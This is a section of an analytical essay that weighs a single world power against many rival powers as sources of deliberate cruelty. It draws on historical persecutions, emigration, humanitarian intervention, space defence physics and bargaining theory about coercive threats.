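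The norm against intervention abandons some people to cruel governments, but it also protects people from invasion, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls it usually beneficial. If any government could invade a neighbour by declaring it cruel, conquerors would use that as a pretext. Hitler justified his moves against Czechoslovakia partly by alleging that it mistreated its German minority. An exception for real atrocities would need someone trustworthy to decide which ones are real, and in a divided world no one has the authority to do that.

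Some people conclude that restraint comes from one power's dominance rather than from a balance of power. In a discussion of the essay on fanaticism, one reader proposed spreading power so that threatened people could fight back against stronger powers, citing the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism as results of unchecked superiority. The reply was that costly wars are more likely between equals, and that the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was far stronger than any other country, were among the most peaceful in terms of wars between states.

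Both arguments are plausible, and they concern different victims. A balance of equal powers protects a people from a foreign conqueror but does little for people whose own government is torturing them, because any rescuer would face an opponent of its own size. A dominant power can rescue them if it is humane, but a cruel one can reach everybody, so the variance argument applies to rescue too.

### Why a small cruel power could last

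The essay on fanaticism suggests that the future may be a "persistent multipolar world" in which fanatics permanently control a small part of what civilisation reaches, rather than a fanatical world empire or the end of fanaticism. The world has nearly always had several powers, and more than one country or company is close to the frontier of AI. The essay also cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gives a 74% chance that power will remain divided when AI transforms the world.

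Several things could keep a fanatical regime in place. Nuclear weapons already protect North Korea, because it can threaten terrible damage to anyone who intervenes, even though its economy is only 30 billion dollars according to *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill's essay for Forethought on how early events could fix the long-term future. AI-run surveillance and propaganda could make revolt hopeless. The essay adds that a ruler might not need surveillance if he could design citizens who wanted to obey him.

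Rescue would also be harder if a regime's police and soldiers were loyal machines. Local fighters took part in each of the three successful invasions. Bengali guerrillas fought alongside India, Cambodian defectors alongside Vietnam, and Ugandan exiles alongside Tanzania. A regime with machine forces would produce no defectors, and an invader would have to do everything alone.

A small share of the future population could still be enormous. Suppose the population grows to a million times today's. One per cent of it would be 80 trillion people, ten thousand times as many as are alive now. If fanatics were certain to keep that one per cent and suffering were proportional to power, the expected suffering would be the same as under a sole ruler with a 1% chance of being a fanatic, but the suffering would be certain to happen.

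A cruel regime could survive with a modest defensive advantage if its rivals put little effort into stopping it. Suppose it holds 1% of the world's resources and its rivals hold the other 99%. If both sides spent everything on the war, the regime would survive only if each unit of resources spent on defence could hold off more than 99 units spent on attack. But if the rivals spent only 1% of their resources on the rescue, and the regime spent a quarter of its own on defence, as the essay estimates North Korea does, the rivals would outspend it by about four to one. A defensive advantage slightly greater than that would then be enough.

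### Would defenders have the upper hand?

MacAskill defines defence dominance as a condition in which holding territory is much easier, and takes far fewer resources, than conquering it. He concedes that past periods of it were temporary. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until new weapons overcame them. He thinks space settlement might be different. If star systems are very hard to conquer, whoever settles them first could hold them indefinitely.

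The physics gives some support. An attacker can send a beam, a missile or an army. A beam travels at the speed of light, so nobody sees it coming, but it can't change course. Someone aiming at a galaxy two million light years away sees targets where they were two million years ago, and the beam takes another two million years to arrive, so anything that moves unpredictably will be elsewhere by then. A very fast missile can adjust its course and doesn't have to slow down at its target.

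An army has to stop when it arrives. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) calls this the fundamental weakness of invasion ships, since they must carry the fuel for braking and then accelerate that fuel too. For a rocket that has to brake from a fraction β of the speed of light, with exhaust leaving at a fraction w, the ratio of its mass before braking to its mass afterwards is

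**((1 + β)/(1 − β))^(1/(2w))**

To stop from half the speed of light, a spacecraft with exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light must set out with 243 (3⁵) tonnes for every tonne that arrives. Exhaust at half the speed of light would cut this to three tonnes, so the size of the handicap depends on technology nobody has yet built.

This matters for cruelty because rescuing prisoners takes an army. A missile that destroyed a regime's prisons would also kill the prisoners, so the weapons best suited to crossing such distances can't be used to free anyone.

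80,000 Hours' *war in space* treats a defender's advantage as good news, because violence that gains the attacker nothing probably won't happen. That is right about wars between civilisations, but the same advantage also prevents outsiders from helping the subjects of a cruel civilisation.

Defence may not dominate. The most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge attacks, so a civilisation would have to choose between being rich and being safe. Unknown physics might let an attacker destroy stars or whole regions. Many military thinkers believe that attack is cheaper than defence in Earth orbit, where satellites follow predictable paths. An article published by the U.S. Department of Defense quotes two officials who hold this view but argues that they are wrong.

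The larger doubt is whether small cruel regimes would have time to build their defences. MacAskill himself expects that rapid progress in AI could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage for one country or alliance. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay in the same series, describes how this could happen without a war. The first power to claim the solar system's unowned resources could increase its energy supply a billionfold and outgrow the others. Small cruel regimes would then be undefended, and whether they had reason to fear the winner would depend on its values.

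### What sets the prevented share

Outsiders stop a cruel ruler only if they know what he is doing, care enough to act, can reach the victims, and find the losses and expense bearable. If any one condition fails, a is zero in that case, so improving another helps little.

In the cases above, other powers usually knew about the cruelty. Nixon's officials had Blood's telegram, and the world had reports on Uganda. Such information could become scarcer if regimes used AI to control what left their territory. Distance would also delay it if civilization spread across the galaxy. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years wide, so news from the far side would be about 100,000 years old, and help would take at least as long again to arrive.

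So far, other powers have most often lacked the will to intervene. Having more neighbours should make it more likely that at least one has it. If each of nine other powers had an independent 5% chance of intervening, there would be a 37% chance that at least one did. In practice, most of them wait for someone else to take on the burden, or share an ideology or alliance that leads them all to ignore the cruelty. In the three cases, only powers that bordered the cruel one intervened, and the chance of a distant power intervening was close to zero.

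The historical record gives a rough estimate of a. If each of the four foreign interventions in Conley and Hazlett's data prevented half of the suffering that the perpetrators would otherwise have caused, a would be about 5%, averaged over all 43 cases. If outside pressure also brought about half of the 16 changes of strategy, and each of those prevented half of the suffering too, a would be about 14%. Counting massacres that never happened because the would-be perpetrators feared their neighbours would raise a by an unknown amount, and weighting the cases by death toll could raise or lower it.

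With a at 5%, p at 1% and suffering proportional to power, ten rulers cause an expected 0.95% of the maximum suffering, and a sole ruler causes 1%. This small advantage disappears if a sole ruler is 5% less likely to be cruel than the average actor, or if threats between the powers add 0.05 percentage points to the expected suffering. If suffering grew only with the square root of power, a would have to be 68% for division to match a sole ruler, and neither figure for a is close to that.

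Defence dominance would lower *a* further, unless the powers agreed on limits before their borders became impassable. They could do this through the AI-enforced agreements discussed earlier, which in MacAskill's version require each country to inspect the other's police and military systems. Enforcing a ban on torture this way would not require an invasion, because the regime's own machines would refuse to torture. The ban would have to be in place before people who wanted to torture took power in any signatory country, and rulers who already wanted to torture would have little reason to sign.

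## Does being able to leave limit persecution?

People can sometimes escape persecution by moving to another country, even when no foreign army will rescue them. Under a single world government there would be no other country to move to, which counts in favour of having many powers. The option to leave might also protect people who stay, if rulers treat their subjects better for fear of losing them. There is good historical evidence that people escape persecution by leaving, but much weaker evidence that the threat of departures restrains cruel rulers.

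### Why rulers might fear departures

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a failing organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. When customers leave a firm, its managers lose money and have a reason to do better. Similarly, a ruler whose subjects leave loses taxes, skilled workers and soldiers.

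Another economist, Charles Tiebout, had modelled something similar for local government in 1956. In his model, each household moves to the town whose combination of taxes and services suits it best, so towns can match people's wishes without a vote. He assumes that there are many towns, that everyone knows what each one offers, and that nobody's job ties them to one place. These assumptions seldom hold for a persecuted minority, though they are roughly true of some well-off Americans choosing a suburb.

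The hope that people's ability to leave would restrain tyrants is much older. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, recalls Montesquieu's claim that once merchants could move their wealth abroad on paper, rulers had to govern more wisely. In 1778 the French statesman Turgot predicted that the chance to escape to America would oblige European governments to be "just and enlightened". Hirschman also describes societies in which leaving was routine. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who found a chief too demanding, or thought he kept too many women for himself, left to join another band.

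Empty land doesn't always make people freer, however. Hirschman notes that where lords already had power over labourers, plentiful land may have encouraged slavery. If workers can walk away and farm for themselves, a lord who needs them must either offer better terms or stop them from leaving.

Two European governments faced this choice in the 1950s. Ireland was losing about 15 people per thousand a year by the end of the decade, mostly to Britain, and in 1958 it adopted an economic plan meant to keep people at home. East Germany was losing people to West Germany, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall. Irish emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman leaves open how much of the decline was due to the plan and how much to Britain's weaker economy.

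A ruler has little reason to keep his subjects content unless he wants something from them. An extortionist may lower his demands to keep his taxpayers from fleeing. But a ruler who wants to be rid of a minority will be glad to see it go, and one who wants it to suffer will close the border. The threat that people will leave is therefore weakest against the zealots who account for most of the expected suffering in the model.

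Being able to leave can also hurt humane governments. Hirschman observes that rich people often move their money abroad when a government plans to tax them more heavily or distribute income more equally. Small countries are especially vulnerable because their owners of capital have many other places to take it. A world of small states might therefore put more pressure on greedy tyrants but make it harder for good governments to relieve poverty.

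### Dissenters in a divided Europe

Several historians credit Europe's division into many states with protecting dissenters. Eric Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that competition between states limited what rulers could do to their subjects. Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), emphasised that scholars with unpopular ideas could cross a border and keep working, because rulers rarely managed to suppress an idea everywhere at once. Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) traces Europe's later freedom and growth to the fact that no one rebuilt a European empire after Rome fell. All three were mainly explaining economic and intellectual progress, and the safety of persecuted people was only part of their subject.

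The Huguenots, France's Protestants, are one of the best-known examples. Henry IV granted them limited toleration in the Edict of Nantes in 1598. From 1681 his grandson Louis XIV had soldiers lodge in Protestant homes and mistreat the families until they converted. In 1685 Louis revoked the edict, ordered Protestant pastors to leave, and forbade other Protestants to go. Men caught at the border could spend the rest of their lives rowing in the king's galleys.

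By most estimates, between 150,000 and 200,000 Huguenots escaped anyway, about a fifth to a quarter of the total. Many went to the Dutch Republic and England. Within weeks of the revocation, the ruler of Brandenburg offered refugees land and tax exemptions, because he wanted skilled people to resettle territory that had lost much of its population in the Thirty Years War.

The losses did not change Louis's policy. In 1689 his military engineer Vauban urged him to take the Huguenots back, partly because so many soldiers, sailors and craftsmen had gone to France's enemies. Louis refused, and French Protestants could not legally marry outside the Catholic Church until 1787. If one king like Louis had ruled all of Europe, the refugees would have had nowhere nearby to go. But the competition Jones describes mostly improved the behaviour of rulers who wanted immigrants and did little for the Protestants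 who remained in France.

A dissenter could also cross a border and find the same danger on the other side. The theologian Michael Servetus, who denied the Trinity, escaped from a Catholic prison in France in 1553. A few months later he passed through Protestant Geneva, where the authorities recognised him and burned him alive. Catholics and Protestants were enemies, but both treated his opinions as a capital crime.

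Rulers also copied each other's expulsions of Jews. England expelled its Jews in 1290, France did so several times in the fourteenth century, and Spain followed in 1492. Many Spanish Jews crossed into Portugal, whose king soon wanted to marry a Spanish princess. Her family made him promise to expel the Jews, but in 1497 he forced most of them to convert instead. Having several kingdoms gave these refugees somewhere to flee, but it also let neighbouring rulers extend the persecution across a border.

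### The Black Death pogroms

The best quantitative evidence on fragmentation and persecution suggests the opposite. *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms* (Finley and Koyama, 2018) studies attacks on Jews in the Holy Roman Empire between 1348 and 1350, when rumours blamed them for spreading the plague by poisoning wells. The empire was a collection of territories in central Europe under an elected emperor whose real authority varied from place to place.

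Finley and Koyama read the entries on 340 Jewish communities in a historical reference work and scored what happened to each one:

| Score | What happened to the community |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody attacked it |
| 2 | The authorities expelled it |
| 3 | Attackers killed a few people |
| 4 | Attackers killed many, but the community survived |
| 5 | Attackers destroyed the whole community |

Only 37 of the 340 communities escaped persecution. Finley and Koyama compared the 64 communities in towns where a bishop, an archbishop or a self-governing city challenged the emperor's authority with the other 276. They adjusted for region, trade routes, local industries, earlier pogroms and the arrival of the plague. Scores were higher by about 0.8 points in the self-governing cities, 1.1 in bishops' seats and 1.2 in archbishops' seats.

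They attribute the difference to tax revenue. The Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, so Jewish moneylenders were a valuable source of tax, and in law the Jews belonged to the emperor. Where his claim was secure, he could expect to tax them for years, which gave him a reason to protect them. But if several authorities claimed the same income, none could count on receiving it later, so each had less to lose from a massacre. The problem resembles overfishing, in which no crew has a reason to spare fish that another crew will catch.

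Emperor Charles IV sometimes sold his rights over Jews he could not protect. He granted the archbishop of Trier the right to the property of the city's Jews if anyone massacred them, and a massacre followed. He also pardoned Nuremberg's council in advance for any harm to the Jews there. When the plague came, townspeople drove Nuremberg's Jews into a square and killed them.

Finley and Koyama are cautious about claiming cause and effect, because nobody assigned authority to towns at random. But they calculate that unmeasured differences between towns would have to matter four to ten times as much as the measured ones to account for the whole link. Some evidence fits their explanation less well. Persecution was worse in the lands of the Habsburgs, the emperor's main competitors, even though the Habsburg duke tried to protect Jews. They attribute this to rivalry between the Habsburgs and the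 emperor's family, but persecution was not similarly worse in the lands of the Wittelsbachs, another powerful dynasty.

The study's main limitation for the variance argument is that it doesn't compare one ruler with many. The 276 other communities include many under territorial princes who were largely independent of the emperor. The danger came from several authorities claiming the same people. A world of many states might avoid this, but only if they didn't dispute each other's territory.

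Finley and Koyama conclude that, without the rule of law, a minority may be safer under a single autocrat than where power is contested. Their explanation holds only if the autocrat values the minority's taxes more than its destruction. They acknowledge that strong, centralised states exterminated minorities in the twentieth century, when rulers such as Hitler cared much less about losing that revenue.

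Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, give further evidence that economic usefulness can protect people. They find that European cities that lost more of their population to the plague were less likely to persecute Jews. They argue that when a shock is severe enough, a majority that depends on a minority's work has more reason to keep that minority alive. Many Jewish survivors in the Empire moved to Poland, whose king had protected Jews during the plague, and to other parts of eastern Europe.

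### Permission, means and somewhere to go

A person can escape only if she has permission to leave or a way to evade the guards, the means to travel and start again, and a country that will let her in.

Governments have often refused people permission to leave. More than two and a half million people had left East Germany by the time the Berlin Wall went up. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, estimate that about 82% of autocracies let some people leave but not others. Over the past fifteen years, about two-thirds of autocracies have used exit visas, lists of people barred from travel or other controls. North Korea and Eritrea allow almost no one to leave. About 34,000 North Koreans have reached the South since the 1990s, roughly one in 800 of the North's population. The threat of losing people can't restrain a ruler who can so easily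 stop them from leaving.

The ability to leave depends on money and skills. Hirschman notes that it is unequal wherever wealth is unequal. Racial discrimination made it more unequal in the United States, and he partly blames this for the decay of the big cities, as those who could leave did and others were left behind. A persecutor can also take away the means to leave. Nazi Germany wanted Jews to emigrate in the 1930s, but it first stripped them of most of their property through special taxes and confiscations. This made it harder for them to travel and gave other countries an excuse to turn them away as paupers.

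The worst obstacle to leaving was finding somewhere to go. In July 1938, at President Roosevelt's invitation, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss refugees from Germany and Austria. Most expressed sympathy but declined to admit more people. The Australian delegate said that his country had no racial problem and did not want to import one. The Dominican Republic offered to take up to 100,000 refugees, but fewer than a thousand settled there.

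Refugees need only one willing country, as do victims waiting for a foreign army, but the governments at Évian did not decide independently. Most faced high unemployment and widespread antisemitism, and each had reason to fear that if it opened its border first, it would receive refugees the others refused.

Even so, more than half of Germany's roughly 500,000 Jews had left by the time war began in September 1939. Some had gone to countries that Germany later conquered. Hirschman left Germany soon after Hitler took power, and according to *We want out/We're staying put* (2021), an essay on his later work, fascist occupations displaced him several more times. The Nazis banned Jewish emigration in October 1941, after they had begun murdering Jews on a vast scale in the east.

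These cases suggest how much escape might add to *a*, the share of deliberate suffering that other powers prevent or victims avoid. If a fifth of a persecuted group gets out in time, as the Huguenots did, and outsiders prevent 5% of what the rest would suffer, *a* is 24%. If suffering is proportional to power and each ruler has a 1% chance of being cruel, expected suffering is then 0.76% of the maximum under ten rulers, compared with 1% under one. At North Korea's rate of escape, leaving would add almost nothing to *a*. Accepting refugees is much cheaper than invading, so escape could still help people whose government has nuclear weapons, but only if that government can't stop them from leaving.

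### When critics leave

Departures can also help a regime survive, because those who leave are often people who would have opposed it. In his 1978 essay, Hirschman writes that the ships carrying Europeans to America before the First World War were full of reformers and revolutionaries. One study of Italy found that areas with more emigration had fewer socialist voters. Hirschman adds that the departures may have made it safer for European governments to extend the vote, so losing its critics doesn't always make a regime harsher.

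Even after building the Wall, East Germany let an average of 25,000 people leave legally each year from 1962 to 1988. Michel and colleagues examined more than 500 randomly chosen applications to test whether it deliberately used emigration to get rid of opponents. Officials were more likely to approve applicants who had actively opposed the regime, but also more likely to have them watched or imprisoned for applying. Michel and colleagues explain the punishment as a way to stop people who merely wanted to move from protesting to get an exit permit. Pensioners found it easier to leave and professionals found it harder, which fits a government trying to keep its most useful workers.

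Other dictators have done the same. During the 1980 boatlift from the port of Mariel, Cuba let out several thousand current and former political prisoners and about 10,000 people who had occupied the Peruvian embassy. In 1972 Idi Amin expelled Uganda's South Asian minority.

A ruler may also have to treat people better when they can't leave. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described how East Germans had resigned themselves to staying after the Wall went up, and how the government had in return given them a higher standard of living than people had in any other communist country. The government still depended on their work, and people with no way out might have rebelled.

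That bargain was already failing. Hungary had opened its border with Austria in September, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. Others began demonstrating in Leipzig. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann counts thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations between 25 September and 18 December. The largest drew more than 300,000 people on 6 November, three days before the Wall fell.

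In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) revised his theory because of the events of 1989 in East Germany. He had mostly treated leaving and protesting as alternatives, but there mass flight and mass demonstrations together brought the government down. Demonstrators chanted "We want out" and "We're staying here", and some meant the second chant as a warning that the government would not get rid of them. The essay *We want out/We're staying put* suggests that people take greater risks in confronting a regime when they know they could escape if the protest failed.

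East Germans knew another country would take them in, because West Germany treated them as its own citizens. Few other people living under dictators have that assurance, so governments elsewhere will more often face less dissent after their critics leave.

Emigration reduces total suffering less if losing critics helps the regime last longer. If a fifth of the victims escape but the regime survives 25% longer as a result, total suffering is unchanged, because four-fifths of the victims suffer for five-quarters as long. If half escape, the regime would have to last twice as long to cancel the gain. Michel and colleagues cite strong evidence that emigration from autocracies helps to spread democratic norms and predicts regime change, so losing critics might shorten a regime's life.

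Under the cruellest governments, emigration may do little to weaken protest, because little protest is possible anyway. Heins (2020) quotes Hirschman's recollection that most young German Jews emigrated after 1933, as he had, and left a severely weakened community behind. Hirschman suspected that guilt about this had led him to write *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, but he also thought that effective protest had become impossible whether people stayed or left. In such a country, each person who gets out reduces the suffering without making a successful revolt less likely.

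### Can freedom rest on the right to leave?

Some political philosophers would base a free society on the right to leave. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a framework in which people form whatever communities they like and nobody may impose one on anyone else. A community could have strict rules that Nozick would reject, because members who disliked them could go elsewhere. Over time, communities that nobody wanted to live in would empty.

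Chandran Kukathas went further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He compared a free society to a sea with many islands, each under its own authority and none subordinate to another. In his view, people have a basic freedom to associate and to dissociate, and a community that respects it need not be liberal in any other way. Kukathas accepts that some communities will treat their members badly, including their children. But he thinks an authority powerful enough to correct them all would be more dangerous, since it could be oppressive too. His argument is close to the variance argument, with small communities in place of states.

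Children are the obvious difficulty, because they can't leave when they are small, and by the time they are old enough, their parents and teachers may have kept them from learning that they could live differently. Nozick recognised this and thought someone would have to make sure children knew about the alternatives. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that girls in strongly patriarchal groups often have the most reason to leave but are the least able to, because their families give them less schooling and marry them off early. A legal right to leave may therefore be of very little use to them.

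The right to leave helps captives even less, and they make up most victims of torture. Fear of arrest may persuade a dissident to leave, but he can't leave once he is in a cell. The right therefore protects people best against persecution that builds slowly enough for them to see it coming, as it did for the Huguenots.

Somebody also has to enforce the right to leave against communities that want to keep their members. Nozick gave this task to a central authority, which in his theory was a minimal state. Independent powers have no such authority over them, so each can stop its own people from leaving. A humane singleton could guarantee free movement between provinces with very different ways of life, which no divided world has ever done. But if the singleton became cruel, moving to another province would be no escape, because the same ruler would govern them all.

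Some slaves in Cuba gained their freedom through an authority above their owners. An 1880 law set rules for how owners had to treat and pay their slaves. In his 1993 essay, Hirschman cites the historian Rebecca Scott's finding that a substantial number of slaves, with help from abolitionists, then won their freedom by bringing charges against owners who broke the rules, rather than by running away.

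## Do rival powers create suffering to coerce each other?

A power that takes no pleasure in cruelty may still cause suffering to coerce a rival. It threatens to do something the rival hates, the rival refuses its demand, and it carries out the threat. This can't happen under a single ruler, who has no rival to coerce. In the full comparison between one ruler and many, T stands for the resulting suffering. Nobody knows how large T would be. It could be negligible, or large enough to offset all the suffering that rescuers and open borders prevent, depending mostly on how many resources a threatener would use to carry out a threat.

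### Threatening what a rival cares about

Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. Bob cares a lot about animal mistreatment and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

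Alice threatens to hurt animals to make Bob pay, not because she is a sadist, so she would have no reason to hurt them if he paid or didn't exist. Strong defences could protect Bob's people from her army, but she could still mistreat animals in her own territory, and Bob couldn't rescue them. Defence dominance is therefore worse for a divided world than it seems if one thinks only of invasions.

A power that threatens to torture its own prisoners can coerce only rivals who care about their suffering, so compassionate powers are the most exposed. The threat also requires a power willing to cause that suffering, so it depends on the powers having different values. The averaging in the variance argument depends on this too. If ten powers had identical humane values, there would be no differences to average out, but they would also have no reason to threaten each other in this way.

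### Why the two sides don't just make a deal

Carrying out a threat or fighting a war usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal would have. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why leaders who weigh the costs would ever fight. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

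More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and that the war would cost the two states c_A and c_B, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. (This p has nothing to do with the chance that a ruler is cruel.) Both then prefer peace to war if A's share lies between

**p − c_A** and **p + c_B**

In the example, that is anywhere from 30% to 70%. The range exists because war is wasteful, and it widens as the waste grows.

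Fearon assumes that the states don't enjoy fighting for its own sake. If fighting gave one state pleasure worth another $50, war would be worth $80 to that state and $30 to the other, and no division of the $100 could satisfy both. A power that hates its rival's people could be in that position, so the usual reasons to expect a deal apply least to fanatics.

Fearon finds two main reasons why states that dislike war might fail to reach a deal. One is that each side knows things the other doesn't, such as its battle plans or how long its people would put up with a war. If both sides in this example were certain of victory, each would value war at $80 and no split would satisfy both. The same is true whenever each side puts its own chance of winning above 70%. They could avoid this by telling each other the truth, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength or determination,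 so neither has much reason to believe the other.

The other reason is that a state may be unable to commit to a bargain. A rising power can promise not to demand more once it is stronger, but nobody can enforce that promise, so its declining neighbour may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

Fearon considers a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, but finds it less convincing because states can pay each other compensation or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid a war. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are another case of the commitment problem. Two claimants could draw lots for a throne, but someone would have to make the loser accept the result.

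Both of Fearon's reasons seem to apply to the Soviet invasion of Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted territory near Leningrad and invaded when Finland refused. He had underestimated how well the Finns would fight, and they had good reason to doubt that he would stop at his first demands. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn and lost their independence the following summer. The war killed about 25,000 Finns and well over 100,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland gave up more land than Stalin had first asked for.

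### Why a threatener would go ahead

Once a target has refused a demand, the threatener gains nothing by carrying out the threat and ends up worse off. A target who sees this will refuse, and a threatener who foresees the refusal won't make the threat. If perfectly rational powers met only once and could not bind themselves in advance, none would ever carry out a threat.

Powers usually deal with each other more than once, though. A power that expects to make many threats has a reason to carry out an early one, even at a loss, so that later targets believe its threats. This also gives it a reason to punish a weak rival more harshly than their dispute alone would justify, since the punishment is mainly meant to convince others.

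A power may also bind itself beforehand, for example by giving the order to a machine that nobody can recall. Suppose it gains G if the target gives in and loses C if it has to carry out the threat. If the target refuses with probability q, the threat is worth making whenever

**q < G/(G + C)**

If the threatener would gain ten times as much from compliance as it would lose by carrying out the threat, this fraction is 10/11, so the threat is worth making even if targets refuse nine times out of ten. The threatener would then carry out nine threats in ten. Threats that take little to carry out are therefore the most dangerous, because they can be worth making even when most targets refuse.

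Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the ways in which advanced AI systems might bind themselves. People can already do this when circumstances help. Lending an expensive camera to a brother seems less risky than lending it to a stranger, because the brother will be around for years, and geography can make some military strategies more believable. Leskelä is more interested in general mechanisms that would let a system commit itself to almost any course of action, and also describes practical problems with them. If such mechanisms worked, they would make honest treaties much easier, but they would also make extortion easier.

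Locking in a demand is risky when the other side is doing so at the same time. Suppose each of two powers can lock in a demand. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both do, both lose 10, and if neither does, nothing changes. When each expects the other to lock in with probability x, locking in is worth (1 − x) − 10x on average and holding back is worth −x. These are equal when x = 0.1. If each power independently locks in with that probability, both will do so in one encounter in a hundred on average.

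Making the collision worse makes the two powers more careful. If each lost 100 in a collision, they would lock in only 1% of the time and collide once in 10,000 encounters, and each power's average loss from collisions would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. This is a reason to expect few threats of mutual ruin, but it applies only if the threatener suffers in the collision. Alice doesn't care about the animals, so a worse fate for them gives her no reason to be careful. The calculation also assumes that both powers judge each other correctly, and a power may misjudge the other if it can't see the other's commitment until after it has made its own.

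### How large could T be?

Ten powers form 90 ordered pairs, each consisting of a possible threatener and a possible target. Suppose that a threat occurs in 1% of these pairs, that threateners carry out a tenth of their threats, and that each threat they carry out uses a tenth of the resources needed for the worst case. Then

**T = 90 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.9%**

This is almost as much as the 1% that ordinary cruelty would cause, under one ruler or ten, if nobody prevented any of it.

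The last of these assumptions is extreme. Each of ten equal powers has only a tenth of the world's resources, so the threatener would be spending everything it had on hurting the people or animals its rival cares about. If it spent a more moderate share, T would be much smaller. The table shows T plus the ordinary cruelty that remains under ten rulers, first if outsiders prevent 5% of that cruelty, then if a fifth of the victims also escape, which raises the prevented share to 24%.

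| Share of its resources the threatener uses | T | Ten powers in total, 5% prevented | Ten powers in total, 24% prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 1.85% | 1.66% |
| A quarter | 0.23% | 1.18% | 0.99% |
| A tenth | 0.09% | 1.04% | 0.85% |
| A hundredth | 0.009% | 0.96% | 0.77% |

If outsiders prevent only 5%, ten powers do worse than a sole ruler once threateners use more than about 6% of their resources. If outsiders prevent 24%, that threshold rises to about 27%.

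The other numbers could also be wrong in either direction. If threats took few resources to carry out, threateners might carry out nine in ten instead of one in ten, which would multiply T by nine. Powers that deal with each other for centuries will also have many occasions to make threats. But if only three of the ten powers were willing to make such threats, there would be 27 dangerous pairs instead of 90, and T would fall to 0.27% even if the threateners used everything they had.

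Adding powers raises T if they all deal with each other. A hundred equal powers form 9,900 pairs, so T would be 9.9% on the original assumptions, even though each power has only a hundredth of the world's resources. If each dealt with only nine others, T would be 0.9% again. So T depends much more on how many rivals each power deals with than on how many powers exist.

People who also care about happiness have a reason to worry about a small T. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that many moral views give bad things more weight than good ones, and that some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than anything that would make up for them. Suppose that powers use 99% of their resources on things a view counts as +1 per unit, and 1% on threats it counts as −100 per unit. The total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the threats slightly outweigh everything else. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that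 we should try hard to prevent such threats even if that means sacrificing other goals, though they say they haven't studied the subject closely. They add that little has been published on it, partly because people fear that discussing threats could encourage them.

### Hostages and ransoms

In Serbia in the autumn of 1941, the German army announced that it would shoot a hundred people for every German soldier the resistance killed and fifty for every one it wounded. In October its troops shot more than 2,000 people in the town of Kragujevac. The royalist resistance leader Draža Mihailović largely stopped attacking the Germans, partly because he feared more massacres, but the communist Partisans kept fighting. The threat worked better on Mihailović, who was less willing to see civilians die, and the army carried it out on a large scale even though it didn't stop the Partisans. Coercion wasn't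 the only motive, since many of the hostages the army shot that autumn were Jews and Roma, whom it was already persecuting.

Kidnapping for ransom is a closer match to Alice's threat, because most kidnappers would rather have the money than a dead hostage. Some governments, including those of the United States and Britain, refuse on principle to make concessions to terrorists, while several in continental Europe have reportedly paid ransoms. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) estimated that successful negotiations by kidnappers encouraged between 64 and 87 per cent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries.

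A 2017 report by New America, a Washington think tank, found that jihadist groups had freed 81% of their European hostages but only 25% of their American ones. It also found no evidence that refusing to pay ransoms had made Americans or Britons less likely to be kidnapped.

Combining the two studies, with the higher estimate from the first, gives 187 people kidnapped from a country that pays ransoms for every 100 from a country that refuses. The country that refuses fails to recover 75 of its 100 people, while the country that pays fails to recover about 36 of its 187. This comparison is crude, because the studies cover different cases and ransoms pay for other violence. Still, a policy that reduces threats can increase the number carried out, and T includes only those.

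Threats between states don't have a good record either. Matthew Cebul and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Art and Cronin of 15 prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy, which found no complete successes and more failures than qualified successes. Decades of American pressure have also failed to make North Korea give up nuclear weapons. Most scholars hold that threats work when people believe them, which depends on the threatener's power and its reputation for resolve. These American threats failed even though the United States had plenty of power.

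Part of the explanation may be that a target must also believe that giving in will make the pressure stop. This affects T in two ways. Threats that seldom work are less tempting, so they should be rarer. But when targets don't trust the threatener to hold back after they give in, more of them will refuse, and more threats will end in harm. This problem is worst for a sadist, because targets believe he will carry out his threat but don't trust him to hold back if they give him what he wants.

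### War between distant civilisations

In a 2018 article on space exploration and suffering risks, Torres argued that settling space would probably put civilisations in constant danger of catastrophic war. As people spread out, their descendants would come to differ in their bodies, cultures and politics, and would have little reason to trust each other. No government could police them all, because its orders could not travel faster than light. Each civilisation would have reason to fear that another might strike first with weapons nobody has yet imagined, and deterrence would be unreliable over such distances. Torres concluded that every second we delay settling space is extremely valuable.

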